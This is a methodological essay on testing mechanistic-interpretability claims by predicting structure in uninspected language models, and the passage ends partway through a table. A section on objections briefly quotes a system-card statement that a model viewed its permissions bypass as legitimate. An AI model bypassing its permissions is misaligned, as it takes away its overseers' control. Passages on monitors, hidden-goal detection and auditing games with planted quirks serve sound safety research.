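# Cross-model predictions as a standard of evidence for interpretability claims

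## Interpretability claims and the models they are made about

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Most of its findings come from studying one network, or a few, in detail. A cross-model prediction is a harder test of such a finding. The researcher states what structure will or will not be found in another model before anyone has examined its relevant internals.

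A typical finding concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how this model completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The model reads text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and its attention heads are components that carry information to the current token from earlier ones. Two of the heads involved in completing these sentences are 5.5 and 6.9, numbered by layer and then by place within the layer. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, these heads put weight on B and raise the model's score for B as the next token. Researchers call heads that behave this way induction heads.

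*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives a simple example. After the single token "N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" and "ancy" as common continuations. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". In the simplest account, two attention heads produce this change. At the position of "athan", a previous-token head records that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer matches the current token to that record, attends to "athan" and copies it as the prediction for the next token.

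Taken literally, the claim about head 5.5 does not apply to another language model. The number identifies a position inside one network, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Even if two networks have the same design and training data, there is no reason to expect the head at a given position to do the same job in both. A claim that could apply to other models has to leave out the position and keep something else, for instance that some head matches repeated tokens and copies what followed them.

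Attention heads with the same label can behave differently, even within one model. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) compared the induction heads in layer 15 of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on a phrase from *Richard III*, repeated seven times. One head attended most to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third roughly evenly to all of them.

### The vocabulary of a claim

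A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers at each layer. These numbers are called activations, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents in them. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle, and a curve at that angle is the feature it represents.

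A single neuron is often the wrong unit to study. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are vectors in activation space that can involve many neurons. They read a direction φ by projecting the activations h onto it (φᵀh). They can also change what the network does by adding a multiple of φ to h, or subtracting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They add that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

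A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. For example, one car detector in InceptionV1 uses features from earlier layers to detect wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The two heads that copy "athan" also form a circuit.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. It can succeed even where the network has no feature for that property. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of layers that have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none yet for a dog's head. Those parts together predict a dog's head very accurately, so a probe will still "find" a dog-head detector there.

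An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, which researchers make to test what a component does. In the common form, activation patching, they run the model f on an input x, swap the activations of some components S for reference values, and measure how far a score M moves:

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S swapped)

For head 5.5, one could insert its output from a text without repetition and see how far the score for the repeated token drops.

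A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation h as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder produces a list of feature strengths z, its decoder D rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

In the loss for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the squared term penalises poor reconstruction, while the term in λ keeps the number of active features small. Barez and colleagues sketch how an SAE could help stop a model that someone has tricked into explaining how to make a bomb. The SAE would split the activations at each token into features, and a monitor would halt the answer when features for explosives started to influence the next word.

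### What counts as one model

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture A, initial parameters θ, and training dataset D. Changing any of these produces a different network, whose internals researchers would have to examine separately.

| What changes | What results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | A new seed | Nine versions of Pythia-160M, an open language model, from one recipe |
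| Architecture, in scale | A new size | Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M |
| Architecture, in design | A new architecture | The image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19 |
| Training data | A new corpus | An image classifier trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet |

A seed is the number that sets a training run's random choices, so changing the seed is the smallest of these steps. Trott suggests starting there because a finding that holds widely should at least hold across networks that differ this little.

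Most researchers want to learn about language models, or neural networks, in general. For that purpose, a study of GPT-2 small is a sample of one from a population that nobody has described. Trott observes that there are no clear principles for what counts as a representative sample of language models, and compares this to a problem in cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about human minds from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

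### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they called deliberately speculative. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (which respond where fine texture meets coarse), in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They had also seen such features in models trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that stronger evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those features form in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation would not be enough to show that two features are the same, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs'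 bodies respond to many of the same pictures. They suspected that universality was likely true, but left open whether most features recur across models as these low-level ones did.

How researchers should spend their time depends on how far universality holds. If it held in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers catalogue across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society, study those, and hope that they "stop changing every year". In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over and others would have to be learned from scratch. Olah later wrote that universality "changes the value of studying a single model".

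*Zoom In* also contains an early version of the predictive test, though for predictions about the brain. If work on artificial networks suggested a feature unknown to biologists, and biologists then found it, Olah and colleagues would have counted that as extremely strong evidence for universality.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are underlying principles to discover, but that each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their results on small networks favoured the weak version.

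For the copying heads, strong universality would mean that every similarly trained language model has a previous-token head and an induction head, connected as they are in GPT-2. Under weak universality, all such models might copy repeated text by matching and retrieving, but the number of heads, their layers and how they divide the work could differ between models. A researcher who believes only the weak form can still make predictions about a model they haven't examined, but the predictions will be vaguer.

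Researchers have not settled on consistent terminology. Barez and colleagues use "weak" for convergence in algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and "strong" for convergence in the internal representations themselves. They regard the weak claim as supported by recurring attention patterns, features and circuits. They consider the strong claim less well supported, because the usual evidence is a numerical measure of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found such results fragile. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers rarely specify whether "universality" refers to learned features, the roles of neurons, circuits or algorithms. Anyone who predicts what a new model contains has to choose one of these meanings, because two networks can share an algorithm but have different circuits.

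### Four ways to test a claim

Researchers can test a claim about a model by running the same model on new inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. It measured how much attention every head paid to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five. The random tokens didn't form sentences about John and Mary, so the result is good evidence that the heads copy more than names.

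New inputs can also show that a description of a model component is too simple. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) re-examined an attention head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied because it helps compute the width of a line of text. On ordinary data, the same head also linked the two tokens of a year (such as 1 and 776) and the pieces of long words. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor their feature-level analysis had revealed this limit.

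A test of this kind can be very strict and still concern one network. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, preregistered six predictions with numerical pass marks for each model, locking them in version control before computing any result on the data set aside for the test. Preregistration guards against picking the best result afterwards, but only the data in this test were new.

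Interventions on the same model test whether a component causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. *Interpretability in the Wild* patched individual paths in GPT-2 small and found two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, that feed the induction heads. Both attend mainly to the previous token, as the theory required. But knocking out the three heads that chiefly write the right name into the answer reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5%, because other heads made up the loss. Olah and colleagues had this kind of test in mind when they called circuits falsifiable. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do, though the edit is still made to the network in which the circuit was found.

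Current evaluation standards mostly test a claim only on the model it was made about. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging an interpretability result: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. None of them requires a prediction about another model. Stability comes closest because it includes agreement across seeds, but those are seeds of the interpretability method. For example, a researcher might train an SAE several times on one language model and check that the same features appear each time, but this wouldn't show whether a second language model has them.

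In a retrospective comparison, researchers examine several models, search for shared structure and report what matches. The evidence in *Zoom In* was of this kind. Such a comparison can show that curve detectors exist in AlexNet and VGG19, which studying InceptionV1 alone could not. But the researchers have already seen the structures when they decide what counts as a match.

In a cross-model prediction, researchers state the claim before they inspect the model. For the copying heads, a researcher might predict that in a certain Pythia network, on repeated random tokens, at least one head in the later half of the layers will place most of its attention on the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and only then measure the network. A model that has been public for years still counts as uninspected if nobody has examined the relevant internals. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a paper on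 which rules survive a language model's training, follows this order. The predictions that the researchers fixed before reading the data include some for public checkpoints (saved copies of models).

In machine learning, "prediction" normally means a model's output, such as the next token. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from the scientific sense, a hypothesis that researchers draw from a mechanism and then test. Even in the scientific sense, many predictions in interpretability are about how the model already under study will behave or fail. Researchers can also combine intervention tests with cross-model tests by predicting what an intervention will do inside a model whose internals nobody has examined.

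### The range of models studied

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of research in the field had covered just three model families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. BERT and GPT are both transformers, the design built around attention heads. The paper argues that because so much work studies transformers, it does not separate observations that are specific to that design from those that are not. It cites methods that have carried over to other designs, for example from transformers to some state space models, which process text through a running internal state. It lists whether the conclusions also carry over as an open question.

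Researchers have since tested a wider range of language models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs one circuit-finding algorithm on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi without tuning it for any family. These models range from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters and differ in how they encode word order and arrange their layers, but all are transformers.

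## Why success on an uninspected model counts as evidence, and when it is not needed

A researcher who studies a trained network makes many choices after seeing how it behaves. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so someone looking for heads that copy repeated text can score them all and keep the best. They can measure how much attention a head pays to the right token, how much it raises that token's score, or how much worse the model does without it. They can also choose how to describe the result, such as "copies names" or "copies whatever repeats". With so many options, some combination of component, measure and description will usually fit the observed behavior, even if the description is wrong about how the network works.

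Philosophers of science call it accommodation when a researcher shapes an explanation to fit what they have already seen. The fit is then weak evidence, because the researcher would probably have found a fit even if the explanation were false.

A prediction about an uninspected model removes much of this freedom. The researcher has to choose a description, a measure and a pass mark before looking inside the new network, and cannot change them if the prediction fails. If it succeeds, lucky choices are a less likely explanation. This argument holds only if the researcher made the prediction without using the new model's relevant internals, and if the prediction would probably have failed had the claim been false.

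### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects evidence that standard methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as significant predictors of the emotional situations because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

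In their own version of the dead salmon experiment, Méloux and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the text model BERT with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The randomized network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the input words, and a probe can use that to predict sentiment.

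Other methods besides probes have this problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Causal abstraction methods match a network's internals to a proposed algorithm, and the paper also cites a proof that existing versions of these methods can, in general, "explain" random networks.

Their diagnosis is that the evidence does not single out one explanation. They treat an explanation e as a simpler model that answers questions q about the network C, and they score it by its average error over the questions of interest:

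L(e) = E_q[ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ]

Here q(C) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the gap between them. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, but often several tie. If two pathways in a network can each produce a behaviour alone, two circuits that each contain only one of the pathways will both pass the test. The heads in GPT-2 small that write the name have backups of this kind. The more candidate explanations a researcher searches through, the more likely a false one will fit.

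Méloux and colleagues propose a simple check, which is to run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The test used 20 random copies, so the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the trained network has to beat every copy to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, the middle layers passed. So did the final layers of Pythia-160M when the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names.

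Méloux and colleagues call this check "a very low bar". Passing it shows that training made a difference in one network, but is not evidence about other networks. A cross-model prediction still needs the check, because an artefact of the method can replicate perfectly across models. For example, a researcher who predicted that a sentiment probe would work on an uninspected BERT would probably be right about that model and ten more, because the probe also works on untrained networks.

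### Prediction and accommodation in the philosophy of science

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), Patrick Maher lists Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among those who held this view, and Mill and Keynes among those who rejected it.

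Karl Popper thought a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we did not know the theory. His best-known example is Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a certain amount, which astronomers checked during the eclipse of 1919. By this standard, there is almost no risk in predicting that a new transformer will have some head that attends to earlier tokens. It is riskier to predict that removing one particular kind of head will stop the model from copying random tokens.

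Maher's own argument uses a coin. Suppose someone watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. We would give that last claim about an even chance. Now suppose they wrote down all 100 results in advance and the first 99 turned out right. We would expect the last to be right too. The two lists are identical, but getting 99 results right in advance is evidence that the person can reliably predict the coin.

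John Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), he argues that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant role for that order. Worrall cares instead about use-novelty, which means that the scientist did not use the evidence to construct the theory. For example, Adams and Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, so that orbit could not also independently test the planet's position. The discovery of Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated was an independent test. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's complaint that if a theory only needs to have the right consequences, a scientist can build any core idea into a theory that has them.

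Worrall's view explains why an old public model can still count as uninspected. By the same reasoning, a model trained next month doesn't count if the researcher looks at it before choosing the measure. Dates are still useful in practice because readers can check when a prediction appeared and when a model came out, but can't easily check what a researcher had looked at.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), explain the advantage of prediction differently. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit every data point, including the noise, and then do badly on new points. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when scientists fail to guard against this, so a claim carefully fitted to known data may still be well supported.

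Testing an explanation on new prompts is one safeguard, but it cannot show whether the explanation fits only the quirks of a single network, because every prompt goes through that network. If the claim is about language models in general, each model is one data point, and many different explanations can fit a single data point.

In Deborah Mayo's account, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and the test would very probably have given a result that fit the claim less well if the claim were false. Mayo and Worrall have debated for decades whether evidence has to be novel, and Mayo holds that it does not, as long as the test was severe. A sentiment probe that also works on random networks does not provide a severe test, even on a model that nobody has inspected.

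Some philosophers doubt that prediction has any special force. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describe Achinstein's view that other factors explain its appeal, such as how the scientist selected the evidence. Selection matters in cross-model tests because a researcher can choose new models that are near copies of the old one. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that someone who has committed to a prediction has a motive to make the data fit it, whereas data that existed before the hypothesis are less likely to have been manipulated in its favour. An interpretability researcher might, for example, count a head just below the threshold as meeting it. Fixing the threshold beforehand reduces this risk, as does having someone else take the measurement.

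### How much a successful prediction is worth

Bayes' rule puts numbers on these ideas. To compare a claim with a rival explanation, multiply the odds in favour of the claim by the Bayes factor:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

Suppose a researcher predicts a certain structure in a new model. The structure has a 0.9 chance of being there if the claim is true and a 0.2 chance if the rival is true. Finding it multiplies the odds of the claim against its rival by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Someone who started at odds of one to four, a probability of 20%, should move to about 53%.

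Now suppose the structure is common, with a 0.85 chance of being there even if the rival is true. Finding it multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and moves the same person from 20% to 21%. It would take 27 independent successes of this kind to raise the odds more than a single success of the first kind does.

| Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | A hit multiplies the odds by | A miss multiplies the odds by |
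|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.44 |

The last row shows why a more precise prediction can be better evidence. A researcher might also predict that the copying head will sit in the later half of the layers and that removing it will halve the model's accuracy on repeated text. These details make the prediction more likely to fail even if the claim is true. But if they reduce the chance of success by a larger factor under the rival than under the claim, a success is stronger evidence than it would be for the vaguer prediction.

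A prediction that a mechanism will be absent from a model can also be a strong test. In the two-head account of copying, an induction head needs a record that a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer. The account therefore implies that a one-layer transformer can't copy this way, and finding the same mechanism in one would show that the account is wrong.

The formula also shows how much accommodation weakens the evidence. Suppose a researcher can try ten descriptions on a model they have already inspected, and each false description has an independent 0.2 chance of fitting. If the rival is true, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If the claim is true, the chance is about 0.99, so finding a description that fits multiplies the odds of the claim by only 1.1. Fixing one description in advance would have kept the factor at 4.5.

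Another hit adds substantial evidence only if it was still unlikely under the rival explanation, given the earlier hits. Suppose the rival is that the structure comes from one training corpus, and that the first hit had a probability of 0.2 under this rival. After that hit, the rival implies that other seeds trained on the same corpus will probably have the structure, say with a probability of 0.9. If the claim being tested also gives a probability of 0.9, a second seed gives a factor of 0.9/0.9 = 1 and adds no evidence. A model trained on a different corpus could still give a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Ten seeds from one recipe can therefore be weaker evidence than two models from different recipes, if the rival is that the structure comes from the recipe.

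Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Randomised networks give one estimate of how often a structure appears without learning, and models that researchers have already examined give another. Even a rough estimate shows whether a prediction is closer to the first row of the table or the second.

### What researchers ask of an interpretability claim

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* says claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It grades four families of methods: SAEs, probes, attention analysis, and concept bottleneck models, which route their decisions through concepts that experts have labelled. None meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a pass for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two.

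Its main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that determines this choice. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and both readings fit the data equally well. The model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be a harmful bias, only if the neuron stands for "doctor". The two readings lead to different predictions about sentences unlike those in the data, so testing the model on such sentences can decide between them.

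This test doesn't require a second model. The paper's reproducibility standard doesn't either, since it concerns finding the same mechanism across runs and small changes. A claim could meet all three standards and still hold for only one network.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that whether a finding generalises depends on its causal assumptions. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, illustrated here with refusal:

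- Association: do certain activations go together with refusal?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence that answers one kind of question does not necessarily answer another. For example, an intervention that changes refusal on the tested prompts may not work on new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the method supports. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the gap between claims and methods to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

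As a remedy, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. Transportability, a branch of causal inference, then gives conditions under which an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Joshi and colleagues mostly have new prompts and data in mind, but the reasoning also applies to new models. A researcher who extends a result from GPT-2 to Pythia has to assume that the two models share whatever produces it.

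A cross-model prediction can test that assumption but can't replace it. If the prediction succeeds and the researcher has no idea why, they know that two models have the structure but have little reason to expect it in a third. To generalize further, they would need either an account of what the models share or a proper sample from the target population.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that if many different networks behave alike, the behaviour should depend mainly on what they have in common, so a description of it can leave out most of the detail of any one network. They compare the theory they hope for to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology, which they call a largely qualitative science so far.

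One of their examples, a scheme for scaling training settings called μP, already makes successful predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet. The best learning rate for a transformer normally falls as the network gets wider. Under μP it stays nearly constant, so engineers can find a good rate on narrow models, which take less compute to train, and use it on a large one. This prediction concerns training rather than internal structure, but it is backed by a mathematical account of what happens as width grows, and few claims about circuits have comparable support.

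Simon and colleagues also report that the representations of different networks are becoming more similar, especially as the networks get larger and better. They add that recent work found this apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If a researcher can make two models look alike by choosing the measure, the choice of correspondence criterion restores the freedom that a prediction should remove. Trott's framework is one attempt to make this criterion precise by separating several senses in which two models can correspond.

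### Predicting the behaviour of one model

Researchers can also test explanations by using them to predict how a single model will respond to new inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in a language model and investigates it by editing the prompt.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

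CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation for the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit will change this behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had moved it by 15 or less. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. There were three such tools:

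- a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature;
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and this did not change when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the original predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain.

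The tool outputs were often relevant. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder's output helped by indicating that the model was probably generating a random integer between min and max. But other outputs were irrelevant or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly identified the edited part as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

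Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor edit prompts or intervene on activations, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore did not cover activation patching or steering. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, also because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment.

Cross-model tests could copy CHIVE's baseline. CHIVE tested whether a predictor with an interpretability tool did better than one that had only read the conversation. The equivalent for a new model is to compare the researcher's prediction with that of someone who knows the architecture and training data but not the proposed mechanism. If both predict the same structure, finding that structure is no evidence for the mechanism.

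CHIVE does not test whether an explanation holds for other models. The explanation "parameter names mislead Gemma" could correctly predict the effect of every edit on Gemma even if the same claim were false of Qwen. Its explanations also describe behaviour rather than internal computation, so success would not have identified a circuit.

### Objections from claims about one model

A safety reviewer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that model, so whether other models share its mechanisms may seem irrelevant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this objection a theoretical basis. They define the field as the search for explanations of a particular model, and they call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match that model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs.

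The objection is right about the claim itself. If the reviewer claims only that a certain direction controls refusal in this model, the proper test is to intervene on this model. A second model is equally likely to contain such a direction whether the claim is true or false, so the Bayes factor is 1 whether or not one is found there.

But the reviewer also relies on tools, and the case for trusting a tool usually comes from other models. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because these had worked in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to hide a quirk and test whether a tool helps an agent find it. Such training tends to leave traces that stand out, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. Natural behaviour seems to leave no such trace, and the tools did not help with it. The two settings differ in both task and model, so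 this was not a clean test of transfer, but it does show that success on specially trained models is poor grounds for trusting a tool on an ordinary one.

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with its models. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it not seen this as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that such claims are only suggestive when they rest on these tools alone, and recommend checking them by experiment where possible. The reviewer can run those experiments on the deployed model. When no clean experiment exists, the tool's record on other models is most of the evidence the reviewer has.

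Another objection is that automation will make general claims unnecessary. If an AI system can examine each new model from scratch, nobody has to predict its contents from older ones. This is plausible for some questions because a complete CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars, and some successful investigations with cheaper investigator models have cost less than a tenth of that. For a developer who wants to explain one odd behaviour, a fresh investigation is probably better than a general theory.

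An automated system can try far more components, measures and descriptions than a person, which increases the risk of accommodation. CHIVE limits this risk by measuring the effect of each edit, whatever the investigator believes about the cause. An automated search for circuits would need a similar check. The claim that an automated system gives correct results on new models is a cross-model claim, so its developers should test the system on models they did not use to build it.

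A claim can also be true of only some models. Under weak universality, two networks may solve the same problem with different circuits, so a correct description of the circuit in one is still correct if the other lacks that circuit. A failed prediction refutes only the claim's scope, and only if the researcher has stated which models the claim covers. Otherwise, they can respond to each failure by narrowing the claim to the models that passed. The narrower claim may well be right, but the researcher has fitted it to the results, so it needs a new prediction.

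Some researchers would instead judge interpretability by its usefulness. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and others, who favour choosing measurable tasks that stand in for the final goal and keeping whatever improves performance on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that this requires evidence about what the method has found. The practical view seems enough for a method that people will use only on the model and inputs where they tested it. If they plan to reuse the method on the next model, they also need to predict whether it will be useful there and check that prediction.

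### Which claims need the test

The need for a cross-model test depends on what a claim says about models that the researcher has not examined.

| Claim | Does it need a cross-model test? | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one network contains this circuit | No | Interventions and a randomised control on that network |
| This direction controls refusal in the deployed model | No | Interventions on that model, with new prompts |
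| This edit to the prompt will remove the error | No | Running the edit |
| This tool detects hidden goals in language models | Yes | Models with known goals that the developers did not use, including ones without planted quirks |
| Training on repetitive text produces induction heads | Yes | New training runs with and without such text |
| Language models copy repeated text with induction heads | Yes | Uninspected models from a stated population, with predictions that a rival would make unlikely |

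A model's next version falls between these cases. A developer may have tested a monitor thoroughly on the current model and then trained that model further. The monitor will probably still work, since the architecture is the same and most of the weights have barely changed, but that is a prediction about a network nobody has inspected. The developer can easily test it by writing down the expected result before running the monitor on the new version.

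## Deciding when two models contain the same structure

Suppose a researcher has found an attention head in one language model that attends to the previous token, and predicts that an uninspected model has one too. Before looking, they need a correspondence criterion, a rule for deciding whether structures in two models count as the same. Almost any network will contain a match if the rule is loose, but if it is very strict, two networks can fail to match merely because their parts are in a different order.

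### Changes that leave the output the same

The claim "head 3 in layer 4 attends to the previous token" cannot be a prediction about another model, and neither can the claim about head 5.5 in GPT-2 small. All heads in a layer read the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping heads 1 and 3 along with their weights leaves the sum the same. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small could be arranged in 12!, or about 479 million, orders without changing the model's output on any text.

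Two models can perform the same computation with different numbers of attention heads. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that one head is equivalent to two heads that share its attention pattern and divide its output between them. A prediction that exactly one head does a certain job could therefore fail on a model that uses two.

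The hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers have the same freedom. Such a layer computes

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where φ acts on each hidden unit separately. To reorder the units with a permutation matrix P, replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The change to W₂ undoes the reordering, so the output is the same.

Rotating the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, can also leave a model's outputs unchanged. This requires rotating everything the layers write to the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it to match. *ARO* (2026) explains that the whole network has to share one rotation, from the embeddings to the final output layer. This works exactly in models that use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector according to its length, because rotation does not change length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average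 of the coordinates, which gives one direction a special role. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that engineers get around this by first rewriting the model in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

Two networks could thus be the same apart from a rotation, and a direction copied from one would mean nothing in the other. But the angles between corresponding directions would be the same in both networks, so a researcher could make predictions about those.

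Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to line up pairs of independently trained networks, including GPT-2 models. Moving in a straight line from one aligned network's weights to the other's then caused little or no rise in the loss. Some of the apparent difference between networks trained from different seeds is therefore only a difference in labelling.

### Trott's five axes

A claim about other models needs a basis for comparison that does not depend on labels. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that neuroscientists have a similar problem, because no two brains are wired identically. They compare cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five similar axes for comparing language models.

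| Axis | What has to match | Sample prediction for an uninspected model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Some head attends mainly to the previous token, and removing it weakens the copying of repeated text |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Which layer it is in, in absolute or relative terms | The head sits about halfway through the layers |
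| Relational | How it connects to other components | An induction head in a later layer reads the head's output |
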